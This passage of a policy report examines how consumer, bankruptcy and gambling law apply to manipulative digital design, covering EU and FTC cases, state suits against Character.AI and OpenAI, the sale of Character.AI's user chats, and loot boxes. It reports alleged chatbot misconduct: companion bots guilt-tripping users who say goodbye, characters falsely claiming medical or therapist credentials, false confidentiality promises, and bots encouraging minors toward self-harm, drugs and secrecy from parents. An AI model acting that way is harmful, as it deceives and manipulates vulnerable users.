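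A private conversation with Replika probably falls outside that definition. Character.AI is more likely to fall within it because it publishes characters written by users, although the chats are still private.

The Commission has used Article 25 against X, formerly Twitter, in another case about a misleading claim. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue checkmark that had once shown that an account was genuine.

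### TikTok's addictive design

The Commission's case against TikTok's addictive design relies on different provisions, Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission can argue that TikTok failed to deal with a risk it should have foreseen, and does not have to identify a false impression or a distorted choice.

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings two years later. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission criticised TikTok for constantly "rewarding" users with new videos, which could put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's design or face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically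 false" and promised to fight them.

The Commission issued further preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on "rabbit holes" of similar videos on November 6 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Commission officials told journalists that the November action was the first by EU regulators to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). None of these findings is final, and almost three years after the case began, it has not forced TikTok to pay a fine or redesign its feed.

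### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. It would apply directly in every member state, extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to all traders and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

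Two of its provisions bear directly on companion chatbots. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the first would define continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". The Commission already reads the current directive this way in its guidance, but that guidance does not bind courts. If the law itself contained the definition, an authority could treat pressure to keep chatting much like pressure to buy.

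The second provision, Article 17, deals with features that encourage compulsive use. It covers autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaked draft, these include interactions with AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people engaged. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and a separate proposal on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

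For the most part, companies would only have to provide an off switch. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. She compares the likely result to cookie banners. An off switch makes more sense for autoplay than for a companion chatbot. Someone who turned off Replika's simulated relationship would have little left to use, though a switch could work for "I miss you" notifications and messages that plead with users not to leave.

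The draft's blacklist of ten dark patterns may prove more useful. It includes repeatedly asking users to change a decision and faking notifications that someone has contacted them. A companion chatbot that argues whenever a user says goodbye arguably does the first, but one that asks "You're leaving already?" only once does not.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal would protect lonely users. The proposal refers to any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, while Domínguez de Olazábal worries that the test is too strict. Severe grief would probably meet it, but ordinary loneliness, which is far more common among users of companion chatbots, might not.

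Some opponents think the proposal goes too far. According to Eastmoney, the German government would rather amend the existing directives, and CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) presents the technology industry's argument that the proposal duplicates current law.

### What enforcement achieved

The FTC has mostly pursued companies over unwanted charges, obstructed cancellations and false claims. Its settlements with Epic and Amazon were large, but much less so relative to the companies' revenue. The table also includes the Match Group case, in which the FTC challenged a misleading guarantee and a difficult cancellation process.

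| Case | From complaint to settlement | Payment | Compared with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | Both announced in December 2022 | $245 million | Under 3% of *Fortnite*'s revenue in 2018 and 2019 |
| Amazon Prime | June 2023 to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | About 6% of subscription revenue in 2024, or 0.4% of total revenue |
| Match Group | September 2019 to August 2025 | $14 million | About 0.4% of revenue in 2024 |

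These percentages are only a rough guide because nobody outside the companies knows how much each design earned. If the Iliad brought in less than $2.5 billion, Amazon lost money on it. Match's payment looks small on almost any assumption about what its designs earned.

The cases were also slow. The FTC began investigating Amazon in March 2021, four and a half years before the settlement, and Match fought its case for nearly six years. The number of companion apps grew about twentyfold in roughly half that time.

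Epic and Amazon changed the specific designs, and the orders make it risky to bring them back. Other companies seem to have learned less. In 2024, 27 consumer authorities from 26 countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76% of them. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reports that Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer protection commissioner, cites a higher figure of 97% of popular platforms. That figure comes from a 2022 study, so it cannot show whether later enforcement helped, and it counts minor patterns alongside serious ones.

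### Whether the law has reached time and attention

Regulators have occasionally acted when a company wasted people's time rather than taking their money. The clearest American example is Credit Karma, a financial website that told users they were "pre-approved" for credit cards. According to the FTC, almost a third of those who applied for some of these offers were turned down. Credit Karma had found in experiments that "pre-approved" attracted more clicks than "excellent odds". In 2022 it agreed to pay $3 million to people who had wasted time applying. The FTC treated the case as ordinary deception, so it depended on a false claim.

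In unfairness cases, courts have counted lost time as part of a larger injury. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) concerned a website that let fraudsters create fake cheques. A federal appeals court counted the time and trouble victims spent getting their money back, but those victims had first lost money from their accounts.

In a separate 2022 case against Epic, the FTC brought claims about children's privacy and also alleged that Epic acted unfairly by turning on live voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers and matching them with strangers. The alleged injuries were bullying, harassment and exposure to traumatic subjects such as suicide. Employees had urged Epic to change the default since 2017. Epic settled and had to turn chat off by default for these players. No court ruled on the FTC's theory, but the agency treated psychological harm from a free feature as a substantial injury.

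In the largest settlement over attention-capturing design, Meta agreed with American states in 2026 to pay $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram. The deal resolved claims that Meta had knowingly hooked children, according to ZwillGen's *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* (2026). The states' 2023 lawsuit relied on state deception and unfairness laws as well as federal children's privacy law. The payment is about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue, which makes it much harder to dismiss as a cost of doing business than Match's. Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features* reports that Florida has since asked a state court to make Meta curb addictive features, arguing that the settlement proves the company can do so.

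European regulators have had one quick success. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings over its addictive effects and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and made the withdrawal permanent that August. The rewards programme was new and easy to separate from the rest of the app, unlike the main feed.

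The law can therefore apply to designs that capture users' attention, but each of these cases had a feature that a typical conversation between an adult and a companion chatbot lacks. Credit Karma made a false claim, the cases against Epic and Meta involved children, and TikTok was large enough to have special legal duties.

### What carries over to companion chatbots

The rules on billing and cancellation apply to companion apps unchanged. If a companion app hides its renewal terms or makes cancelling difficult, ROSCA applies to it as it does to Prime. An inspector can document the problem with screenshots, as Rauh and colleagues did.

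The law on false claims also applies well to companion chatbots when the claims concern facts that users cannot check, such as who reads the chats or whether a therapist helped design the product. A 2024 case against NGL, an anonymous messaging app, shows how the law can extend to messages that a product sends. According to the FTC, NGL sent its users invented messages such as "are you straight?" that appeared to come from people they knew, and then sold hints about the sender. The company agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. A companion chatbot that openly presents itself as AI does not deceive people in the same way.

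Deception and unfairness law fits emotional pressure poorly when the operator makes no false statement and charges nothing. "You're leaving already?" is not a factual claim, and a free user who stays another minute has lost no money. If a paying subscriber's companion chatbot begs her not to leave, the operator probably still complies with ROSCA, because the cancel button in her settings works.

Unfairness could still cover such messages if the FTC defined the practice narrowly, as pressure applied after a user has said goodbye. The injury would be time lost across millions of conversations, subscriptions people kept because of the pressure, and, for some heavy users, damage to sleep or health. Users can close the app, but in its 1980 statement the FTC described unfair sellers as exploiting "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". A message designed to override a decision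 the user has just announced fits that description. The countervailing benefits look small. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the farewell message that most effectively kept users chatting did not increase their enjoyment, and Flourish operated without such messages.

The injury is the weakest part of this argument. The most effective farewell in those experiments kept people for just over 80 extra seconds, which a court might consider trivial even across millions of users. Participants also had a prominent button for leaving. The FTC would have a stronger case if the users were children, since it already treated harm to children as substantial in the Epic chat case, or if internal tests showed that an operator chose its farewells because they kept vulnerable users talking for hours.

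Any order would also have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order to maintain "reasonable" data security because it was too vague to enforce. A court would probably throw out an order to stop manipulating users emotionally for the same reason. But a company could follow an order to answer a goodbye with one neutral message, and an inspector could check that it did.

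## Consumer protection cases against chatbot companies

State officials have done more than the FTC to apply general consumer law to chatbots. Since January 2026 they have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and false assurances about safety. None of these cases appears to have reached a judgment, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy before any court had decided the states' claims.

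### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026. By mid-October no other attorney general had sued the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a news report on the states' court filings.

Kentucky accuses Character.AI of marketing its product as harmless although the characters exposed minors to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes two of the suit's privacy claims. The first is that the company failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13. The second is that it used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

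The privacy claims are probably easier to prove than the manipulation claims. Company records should show whether a parent consented and what data went into a model. To prove that a character manipulated a child, the state needs the chats, and Character.AI can reply that a user wrote the character.

Kentucky is seeking a court order changing the company's practices and civil penalties, which can reach $2,000 per wilful violation under the state's consumer protection statute. The suit appears to still be open. A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, but a state enforcing its consumer laws can usually continue until the court issues an order or sets a penalty. It must then collect any penalty through the bankruptcy, like any other creditor. The company's bankruptcy doesn't automatically protect its founders.

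Kentucky's complaint also gives the most detailed figures on Character.AI's users. Company records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 13, 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The true number of minors was probably higher, since a child could enter a false birthdate. Estimates of active use differ. The states have cited more than 20 million monthly users. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that a Justice Department filing from October 2026 gives 12 million worldwide, who typically spend two hours a day on the platform. The two figures may come from different dates.

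### A character posing as a doctor

Pennsylvania's medical board took action on May 1, 2026, alleging that a Character.AI character had claimed to be a licensed medical doctor. The case appears unresolved. Licensing boards usually seek an order to stop unlicensed practice, and they don't have to show that a patient lost money.

A case about a chatbot character's claim to hold a medical licence is simpler than one about emotional pressure, because the claim is either true or false and obviously matters to someone deciding whether to follow medical advice. Character.AI can point out that it labels its characters as fictional, and a user who starts a scene in a hospital drama presumably knows that the surgeon is invented. That defence is weaker when a user asks a "doctor" about real symptoms and the character insists that it is qualified.

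Promises of confidentiality raise a similar problem. Jones quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." According to the company's documentation, it trains models on users' interactions, so an enforcer could treat the promise as ordinary deception.

Licensing law covers only the professions that states license. A character that claims to be a psychiatrist may break it, but one that claims to be a girlfriend does not, even if both give the same advice about medication.

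### Two suits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. It has asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails.

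A court could enforce the first request fairly easily once it had decided how OpenAI should check ages. The second is much broader and would affect every use of the company's models, including those unrelated to companionship. The court would have to specify who the third parties are, what they must test and what result would allow development to continue, or the order might be too vague to enforce, like the data security order in *LabMD*. The court does not appear to have ruled on either request.

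The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 are seeking penalties and safeguards, and their suit looks more like a conventional consumer protection case. They claim that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, which correspond roughly to claims of unfairness and deception. Treating the groups separately makes sense because a state can argue that a child could not reasonably avoid an injury even where an adult could have closed the app.

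This suit is at an early stage, but it could be an important test of whether general consumer law applies to a chatbot that most people don't use as a companion. The states don't need to prove that ChatGPT meets a statutory definition of a companion chatbot, because consumer protection law covers all kinds of products. They do have to connect particular injuries or false beliefs to something OpenAI did, and the company can point to the many people who use ChatGPT without harm.

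### The FTC's inquiry and the Replika complaint

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its operator, Luka, misrepresented research on the app's benefits and designed the companion to make users emotionally dependent. Their examples included intimate messages that companions sent early in the relationship and upgrade prompts that appeared during emotionally charged conversations.

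This was a fairly complete test of the law on deceptive and unfair practices. The FTC could check the research claims against the studies, much as it would for a diet pill. It would have more trouble challenging the early intimacy, because it would need to identify a substantial injury. The upgrade prompts would be easier to challenge than the intimacy but harder than the research claims, since they led to a payment but did not necessarily involve a false statement.

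The FTC has no duty to act on such complaints, and it does not appear to have brought a case against Luka. Italy's data protection authority has fined the company, but under privacy law.

In September 2025, the FTC sent information orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Luka. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency asked about revenue, safety testing, and how the companies develop and approve characters.

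The inquiry does not appear to have led to a case either. These studies can be slow. In December 2020 the FTC ordered social media and video companies to hand over information, and it published its report in September 2024. The answers to this inquiry could still be valuable, since they might include operators' internal tests of farewell messages.

In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair a few days later, dissented from the referral. The Justice Department does not appear to have filed the case.

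### Why Character.AI failed

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if it did not find a suitable buyer.

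Character.AI's court papers put more emphasis on money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as saying that AI entertainment had "proven to be costly to develop and grow". The company wrote that high costs, together with potential legal liabilities and "regulatory engagement", had left it unable to generate enough cash. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was still burning through cash after making the product worse for its users.

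Computing costs are a particular problem for companion chatbots. A social network can show the same video to a million people, but Character.AI has to generate a new reply to every message, so a free user who chats for two hours costs much more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes. An operator that keeps free users talking longer may lose more money unless it can sell them subscriptions or show them enough advertising.

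Google hired both of the company's founders in 2024 and licensed its technology. Families had also sued the company over children's deaths and injuries, and the best-known of those cases settled in October 2026.

State enforcement therefore should not get credit for the bankruptcy. No attorney general had won a penalty from Character.AI, and only Kentucky's had sued it. Investigations and lawsuits presumably added to its legal bills and made investors more cautious, but the company might well have run out of money without them.

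### From the filing to the auction

A company selling its assets in bankruptcy often recruits a "stalking horse", a first bidder whose offer sets a minimum price. Character.AI's stalking horse was Disney, which offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The licence excluded the app, the brand and users' conversations, so Character.AI still had to find a buyer for the platform.

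| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 12 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy in Delaware |
| October 13 | Disney becomes the opening bidder, at $20 million |
| October 14 | 40 attorneys general list conditions for any sale |
| October 27 | The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, asks for a privacy ombudsman |
| November 4 | The court approves the bidding procedures |
| November 14 | Character.AI names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities |
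| November 18 | The US Trustee appoints the ombudsman on the court's order |
| November 20 | 42 attorneys general object to the sale terms |
| December 2 | Character.AI announces that Smirks and Pangs has won the platform |
| December 7–8 | The court is due to hear arguments about the sale |

### The conditions the states wanted

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed their notice two days after the bankruptcy began. They had tried to negotiate changes with Character.AI but "could not reach agreement" before the filing. Their investigations had found possible violations involving sexual and violent content, weak age checks, false claims about safety and characters posing as professionals. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026) adds that chatbots had encouraged children to use illegal drugs and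 to hide content from their parents.

The states wanted any buyer to:

- check ages by some method other than asking for a birthdate
- restrict open-ended chats for minors
- remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- keep safeguards for users in crisis
- run a privacy programme
- let users opt out of targeted advertising on all their devices
- train models on chats only in ways that users, or their parents, had validly agreed to
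- let users delete their data before the sale
- stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human.

Most of these conditions are specific enough for an inspector to check. They also show what the states might have demanded in an ordinary settlement. None of them directly prohibits emotional pressure, such as guilt-tripping a user who wants to leave.

Character.AI had already done some of this voluntarily. It removed open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 and has called its measures "extraordinary steps" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The states replied that the restriction missed any minor the company failed to identify and did not cover a feature called Stories. A purchaser could also reverse it. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) says that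 a purchaser could reverse the company's voluntary measures in general.

A serious weakness of voluntary safeguards is that a new owner can reverse them. Character.AI gave up a popular feature under pressure from parents and regulators. A new owner that needs to recover its investment has an obvious reason to bring the feature back, and little would stop it without a court order or a statute. If the states had reached a settlement before October, they could have asked for terms that bound any successor.

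Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's 48-page draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions.

### Penalties and an insolvent company

The sale also shows that a financial penalty can achieve little once a company has run out of money. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. If the court agrees, people and states with claims against the old company will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer.

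The platform and the Disney licence together brought in only about $45 million in cash. Split among the 2.1 million accounts that declared an age under 18, that would be about $21 each, even if no other creditor received anything. In a US bankruptcy liquidation, most fines are paid only after ordinary creditors, so a penalty owed to Kentucky could come behind the company's unpaid bills.

An order to change the product would be more useful to the states than a penalty, but only if it applied to the buyer. The threat of a large fine may still deter a company with healthy finances, and OpenAI has far more to lose than Character.AI had. It does much less to deter a small companion app company that expects to be acquired or go out of business within a few years.

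### Selling the chats

Character.AI's most sensitive asset was its store of conversations, which included sexual role-play and talks with "therapists" about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, and the company had given risk scores to users it flagged. Removing names would not necessarily make the chats anonymous, because people describe their jobs, homes and relationships in them.

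Bankruptcy law gives users less protection than they might expect. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the Bankruptcy Code restricts a sale of personal data only if the company's privacy policy prohibited the transfer when the company filed for bankruptcy. Even then, the sale can go ahead if an ombudsman advises the court on the effects on consumers and the court approves the sale after a hearing.

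Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer, so it did not need an ombudsman. It also said it was too short of cash for a much longer process. The US Trustee called the policy ambiguous and pointed out that the company had revised it on July 1, 2026, when it was already looking for a buyer. The states quoted the company's statement that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration".

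Perversely, the Bankruptcy Code restricts a company that promises never to transfer its users' data, but may not restrict one that reserves the right to do so in its small print. Hardly anyone reads that small print, and Character.AI's chatbots were more reassuring. When asked about privacy, one replied that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". Under consumer protection law, anything a company tells its customers can count, but the Bankruptcy Code's test focuses on the privacy policy.

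At a hearing on October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged Character.AI to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The court later ordered the appointment (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*), and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. She can only advise the court, so her appointment did not itself impose any conditions on a buyer.

The first offer for the platform increased the states' concerns. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal depended on a court order transferring users' chats without asking for their consent again, and that the company's privacy promises would end once the sale closed. In *What the therapist bot heard* (2026), Rijo reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the conversations.

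In November, the 42 attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could pass the chats to another company without telling anyone. They also objected that the buyer had registered as a company only the day before Character.AI selected it, and that the contract did not name its investors. Bidders, they complained, had received information about Character.AI's safety failures that the court had not. They asked the judge to reject the terms and argued that any sale must leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

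### What the winning bidder would get

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI platform with a bid worth more than $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a venture fund called Octave Fund I owns Smirks and Pangs. Disney kept its $20 million licence and acquired some of Character.AI's legal claims.

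The cash price is little more than a dollar per US account, and that also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. The conversations still have some value to a buyer, because users would have much less reason to stay if their characters lost that history.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a reasonable argument, since many users would be upset to lose a companion, and blocking the sale could lead to a shutdown. But it only justifies letting the buyer use the chats to run the service, not letting it resell them or use them for advertising.

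The company also announced that no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data, would go to the buyer. This is the clearest concession to the states, which had asked for it. Its value depends on how accurately Character.AI identified minors. The states believe the company misclassified many of them as adults between 2022 and 2025, and the chats of any minors it misclassified would go to the buyer.

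Leaving out children's accounts also does not remove what the models may have learned from them. Jones points to two earlier FTC cases with a stronger remedy. In 2022 the agency required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy data it had collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo app, along with any models built from that data. The FTC had imposed a similar order on Everalbum, a photo app that used customers' pictures for facial recognition.

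The states cited such cases in their November objection and asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Excluding those models would address the problem more fully than deleting accounts, but it could also leave the buyer's platform without a working chatbot. Creditors would then receive less, and users might lose the service. Character.AI has told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from, so the court could at least identify the affected models before deciding. The court has not yet ruled on the sale.

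## Gambling law and paid random rewards in games

Most of the states' claims against chatbot companies depend on a false statement or an injury, but gambling law applies without either. A casino that publishes accurate odds and never misleads a customer still needs a licence, because the law regulates the bet itself. Paid loot boxes look a lot like bets, and government responses to them have ranged from a ban to a voluntary code.

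### Payment, chance and prize

*New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, sets out three elements that American gambling laws generally share. The player must pay something of value, chance must affect the outcome, and the winner must receive a prize. If any element is missing, the product isn't gambling.

Loot boxes always involve chance, so publishers have focused on the other two elements of gambling, consideration and prize. A publisher can sell boxes for virtual currency and argue that the currency has no value. It can also lock each item to the player's account so that the winner cannot sell it. Frankfurt Kurnit cautions that these arguments reflect a view shared among video game lawyers, not settled law.

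The arguments have so far worked in most American cases. In *Mai v. Supercell* (2023), players of the mobile game *Clash Royale* sued its developer under California law. The judge dismissed the case, partly because the players had received the boxes they paid for and partly because the items had no measurable monetary value. Supercell's terms banned players from selling items, and unofficial markets did not change the result. National Law Review's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes as Illegal Gambling* (2026) describes similar rulings for Apple and Google. The main exception is *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), in which a federal appeals court found that an operator's virtual chips broke Washington law because they extended play and players could transfer them.

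Under this test, the law is less likely to protect a teenager who spends $400 on a character she can never resell than one who can get some of the money back, even though the first teenager is worse off.

### Belgium's ban

Belgium's gambling statute avoids the problem by counting any kind of gain as a prize. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes were unlicensed gambling and threatened companies with prosecution. Some well-known publishers removed them from their games in Belgium.

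In *Breaking Ban* (2023), Leon Xiao examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium four years after the ban and found that 82 still sold random rewards. Among games rated suitable for children aged 12 and over, 80.2% did.

The commission had the staff and budget to monitor casinos and betting shops, but not a market of small developers based mostly abroad. *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?* (Xiao and Denoo, 2023) also attributes the weak enforcement partly to a lack of funding. The problem has continued. *Widespread Illegal Advertising of Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games in Belgium* (Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues, 2025) found many illegal advertisements in Meta's public ad archive.

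Xiao argues that an unenforced ban can do harm. Parents may assume that the games on sale are safe, and companies that obey the law lose customers to those that ignore it. Players could also easily get around the technical blocks, and the most determined were probably the heaviest spenders. He advises other countries against a blanket ban. His results are stronger evidence against banning loot boxes without funding enforcement than against bans in general.

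### The Dutch fine

The Dutch gambling regulator took a narrower approach. In 2018 it studied ten games with loot boxes and found that four broke the law because players could trade the prizes outside the game, which gave the prizes a market value. One of the four was *FIFA*, in which Electronic Arts (EA) sold random packs of footballers.

EA refused to remove the packs. In October 2020 a court allowed the regulator to charge the company €500,000 for every week it kept selling them, up to €10 million, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Dutch court overrules decision to fine EA €10 million*. The court treated opening a pack as a separate game of chance because players could do it without playing a football match (AKD's *Loot boxes are legal in the Netherlands* (2022)).

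The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, reversed the decision in March 2022. It ruled that opening packs "is not an isolated game" but part of a larger one, as PC Gamer's *Electronic Arts gets $11M loot box fine overturned* reports. The larger game is a football game that depends mainly on skill, so EA did not need a gambling licence. The two courts disagreed about whether to judge the same purchase separately or as part of the whole product.

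In June 2022, politicians from six Dutch parties called for stricter rules and a possible ban (Clifford Chance's *The ultimate loot drop* (2022)).

### Laws that require companies to disclose the odds

China allows paid loot boxes but has required companies to publish the odds since 2017. Xiao and Park (2025) report in *Better than industry self-regulation* that 95.6% of the top games with loot boxes disclosed odds in 2020 and 96.9% in 2024. However, most companies put the odds where players would have trouble finding them. Games that disclosed the odds for their main loot boxes often omitted the odds for less important ones.

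South Korea began with industry self-regulation in 2017. The industry body published a monthly list of games that broke its rules, and *Dota 2*, made by the American company Valve, stayed on the list for more than five years. In January 2024 the country's consumer regulator fined Nexon, a leading South Korean publisher, about $8.9 million for knowingly publishing false odds in *MapleStory*. The regulator relied on the company's internal documents.

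A South Korean law requiring games to disclose the odds took effect that March. Xiao and Park examined the top 100 iPhone games in the first weeks after that and found odds in 84.4% of those with loot boxes. The government can order a company to publish or correct its odds, but the maximum fine for ignoring an order is only about $14,500. The maximum prison sentence of two years may be more of a deterrent.

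It is less clear that disclosure helps players. In one survey of Chinese players who had seen the odds, most said the figures did not change what they bought. About 20% said they spent less, and about 10% said they spent more. People may not remember their spending accurately. Xiao and Park also found no published research on whether players understand the percentages.

### Self-regulation in the United Kingdom

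The UK government decided in July 2022 to let the industry regulate itself before considering a law. Ukie, the games industry's trade body, published 11 principles a year later and gave companies another year to comply.

Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested three of the principles on the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games, using one list from January 2024 and another from July. They played each game for an hour and gave their age as 17 whenever a game asked. Among the games with loot boxes:

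- none asked for a parent's consent before letting a minor buy
- 23.5% disclosed that they contained loot boxes
- 8.6% gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found.

Xiao and Lund sent their first results to Ukie and Apple in June 2024 and asked for stricter enforcement. Every game that had broken the rules before the deadline was still breaking them months later. These figures probably overstate the industry's overall compliance, because some of the most popular games had already started complying as a result of earlier studies.

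Ukie cannot remove a game from sale. Apple can, but it takes a commission of 15% to 30% on each purchase. *What are the odds?*, an earlier UK audit, describes this as a conflict of interest. The audit found that 64% of games with loot boxes disclosed odds. The 8.6% figure counts only games that disclosed the odds for all their boxes, so the difference does not mean that compliance collapsed.

The next table compares the share of top iPhone games with loot boxes that disclosed any odds.

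| Country | Basis of the requirement | Games disclosing odds |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2024 | Specific law | 96.9% |
| South Korea, 2024 | Specific law | 84.4% |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Apple's own rule | 64.0% |
| Netherlands | General consumer law, as regulators interpret it | About a third |

The pattern suggests that a specific law works better than a voluntary rule, although the countries differ in other ways. Xiao led or co-wrote most of these studies, so a weakness in his method would affect much of the evidence.

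### The *Genshin Impact* settlement

In January 2025 the FTC announced a $20 million settlement with Cognosphere, the company behind *Genshin Impact*. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2025) describes the case as the US government's first action over loot boxes. The agency relied on consumer protection and children's privacy law, so it did not have to prove that the game was gambling.

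The case shows how a company can publish odds and still mislead people. Players paid for random draws in the hope of getting powerful "five-star" heroes, and the game ran promotions for particular heroes. *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) describes a promotion that advertised a "massive drop-rate boost". A "Details" button led to the figure 50%, the chance that a five-star hero, once won, would be the promoted one. A second button led to the figure 0.6%, the chance of winning any five-star hero. The chance of getting the promoted hero in one draw was therefore 0.3%.

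Under the settlement, Cognosphere must get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to children under 16. It must also disclose the odds and let players buy boxes directly with real money. Players previously had to convert dollars through several virtual currencies.

The commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case, but Ferguson and another commissioner rejected three of its five counts. Ferguson thought players could work out the price of a draw and parents could withhold their credit cards. He also wrote that no precedent made marketing illegal for being too enticing. He allowed that selling "virtual slot machines" to children might be unfair, but said the FTC would need strong evidence of substantial injury. A case against an emotionally manipulative chatbot would face the same objection.

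### What a 0.6% chance costs

Most people can't tell from a percentage how much they are likely to spend. Suppose a draw costs $2.50 and has a 0.6% chance of producing the prize. The average number of draws needed is 1 divided by the chance of winning, so a player would need 1/0.006, or about 167 draws, at a cost of about $417.

Many players would need more. The chance of losing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after 167 draws about 37% of players would still have nothing. To find how many draws give a 95% chance of winning, set the chance of losing every time to 5% and solve for *n*:

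*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a 0.6% chance, that comes to about 498 draws.

| Chance per draw | Average draws | Average cost | Draws for a 95% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 167 | $417 | 498 | $1,245 |
| 0.3% | 333 | $833 | 998 | $2,495 |

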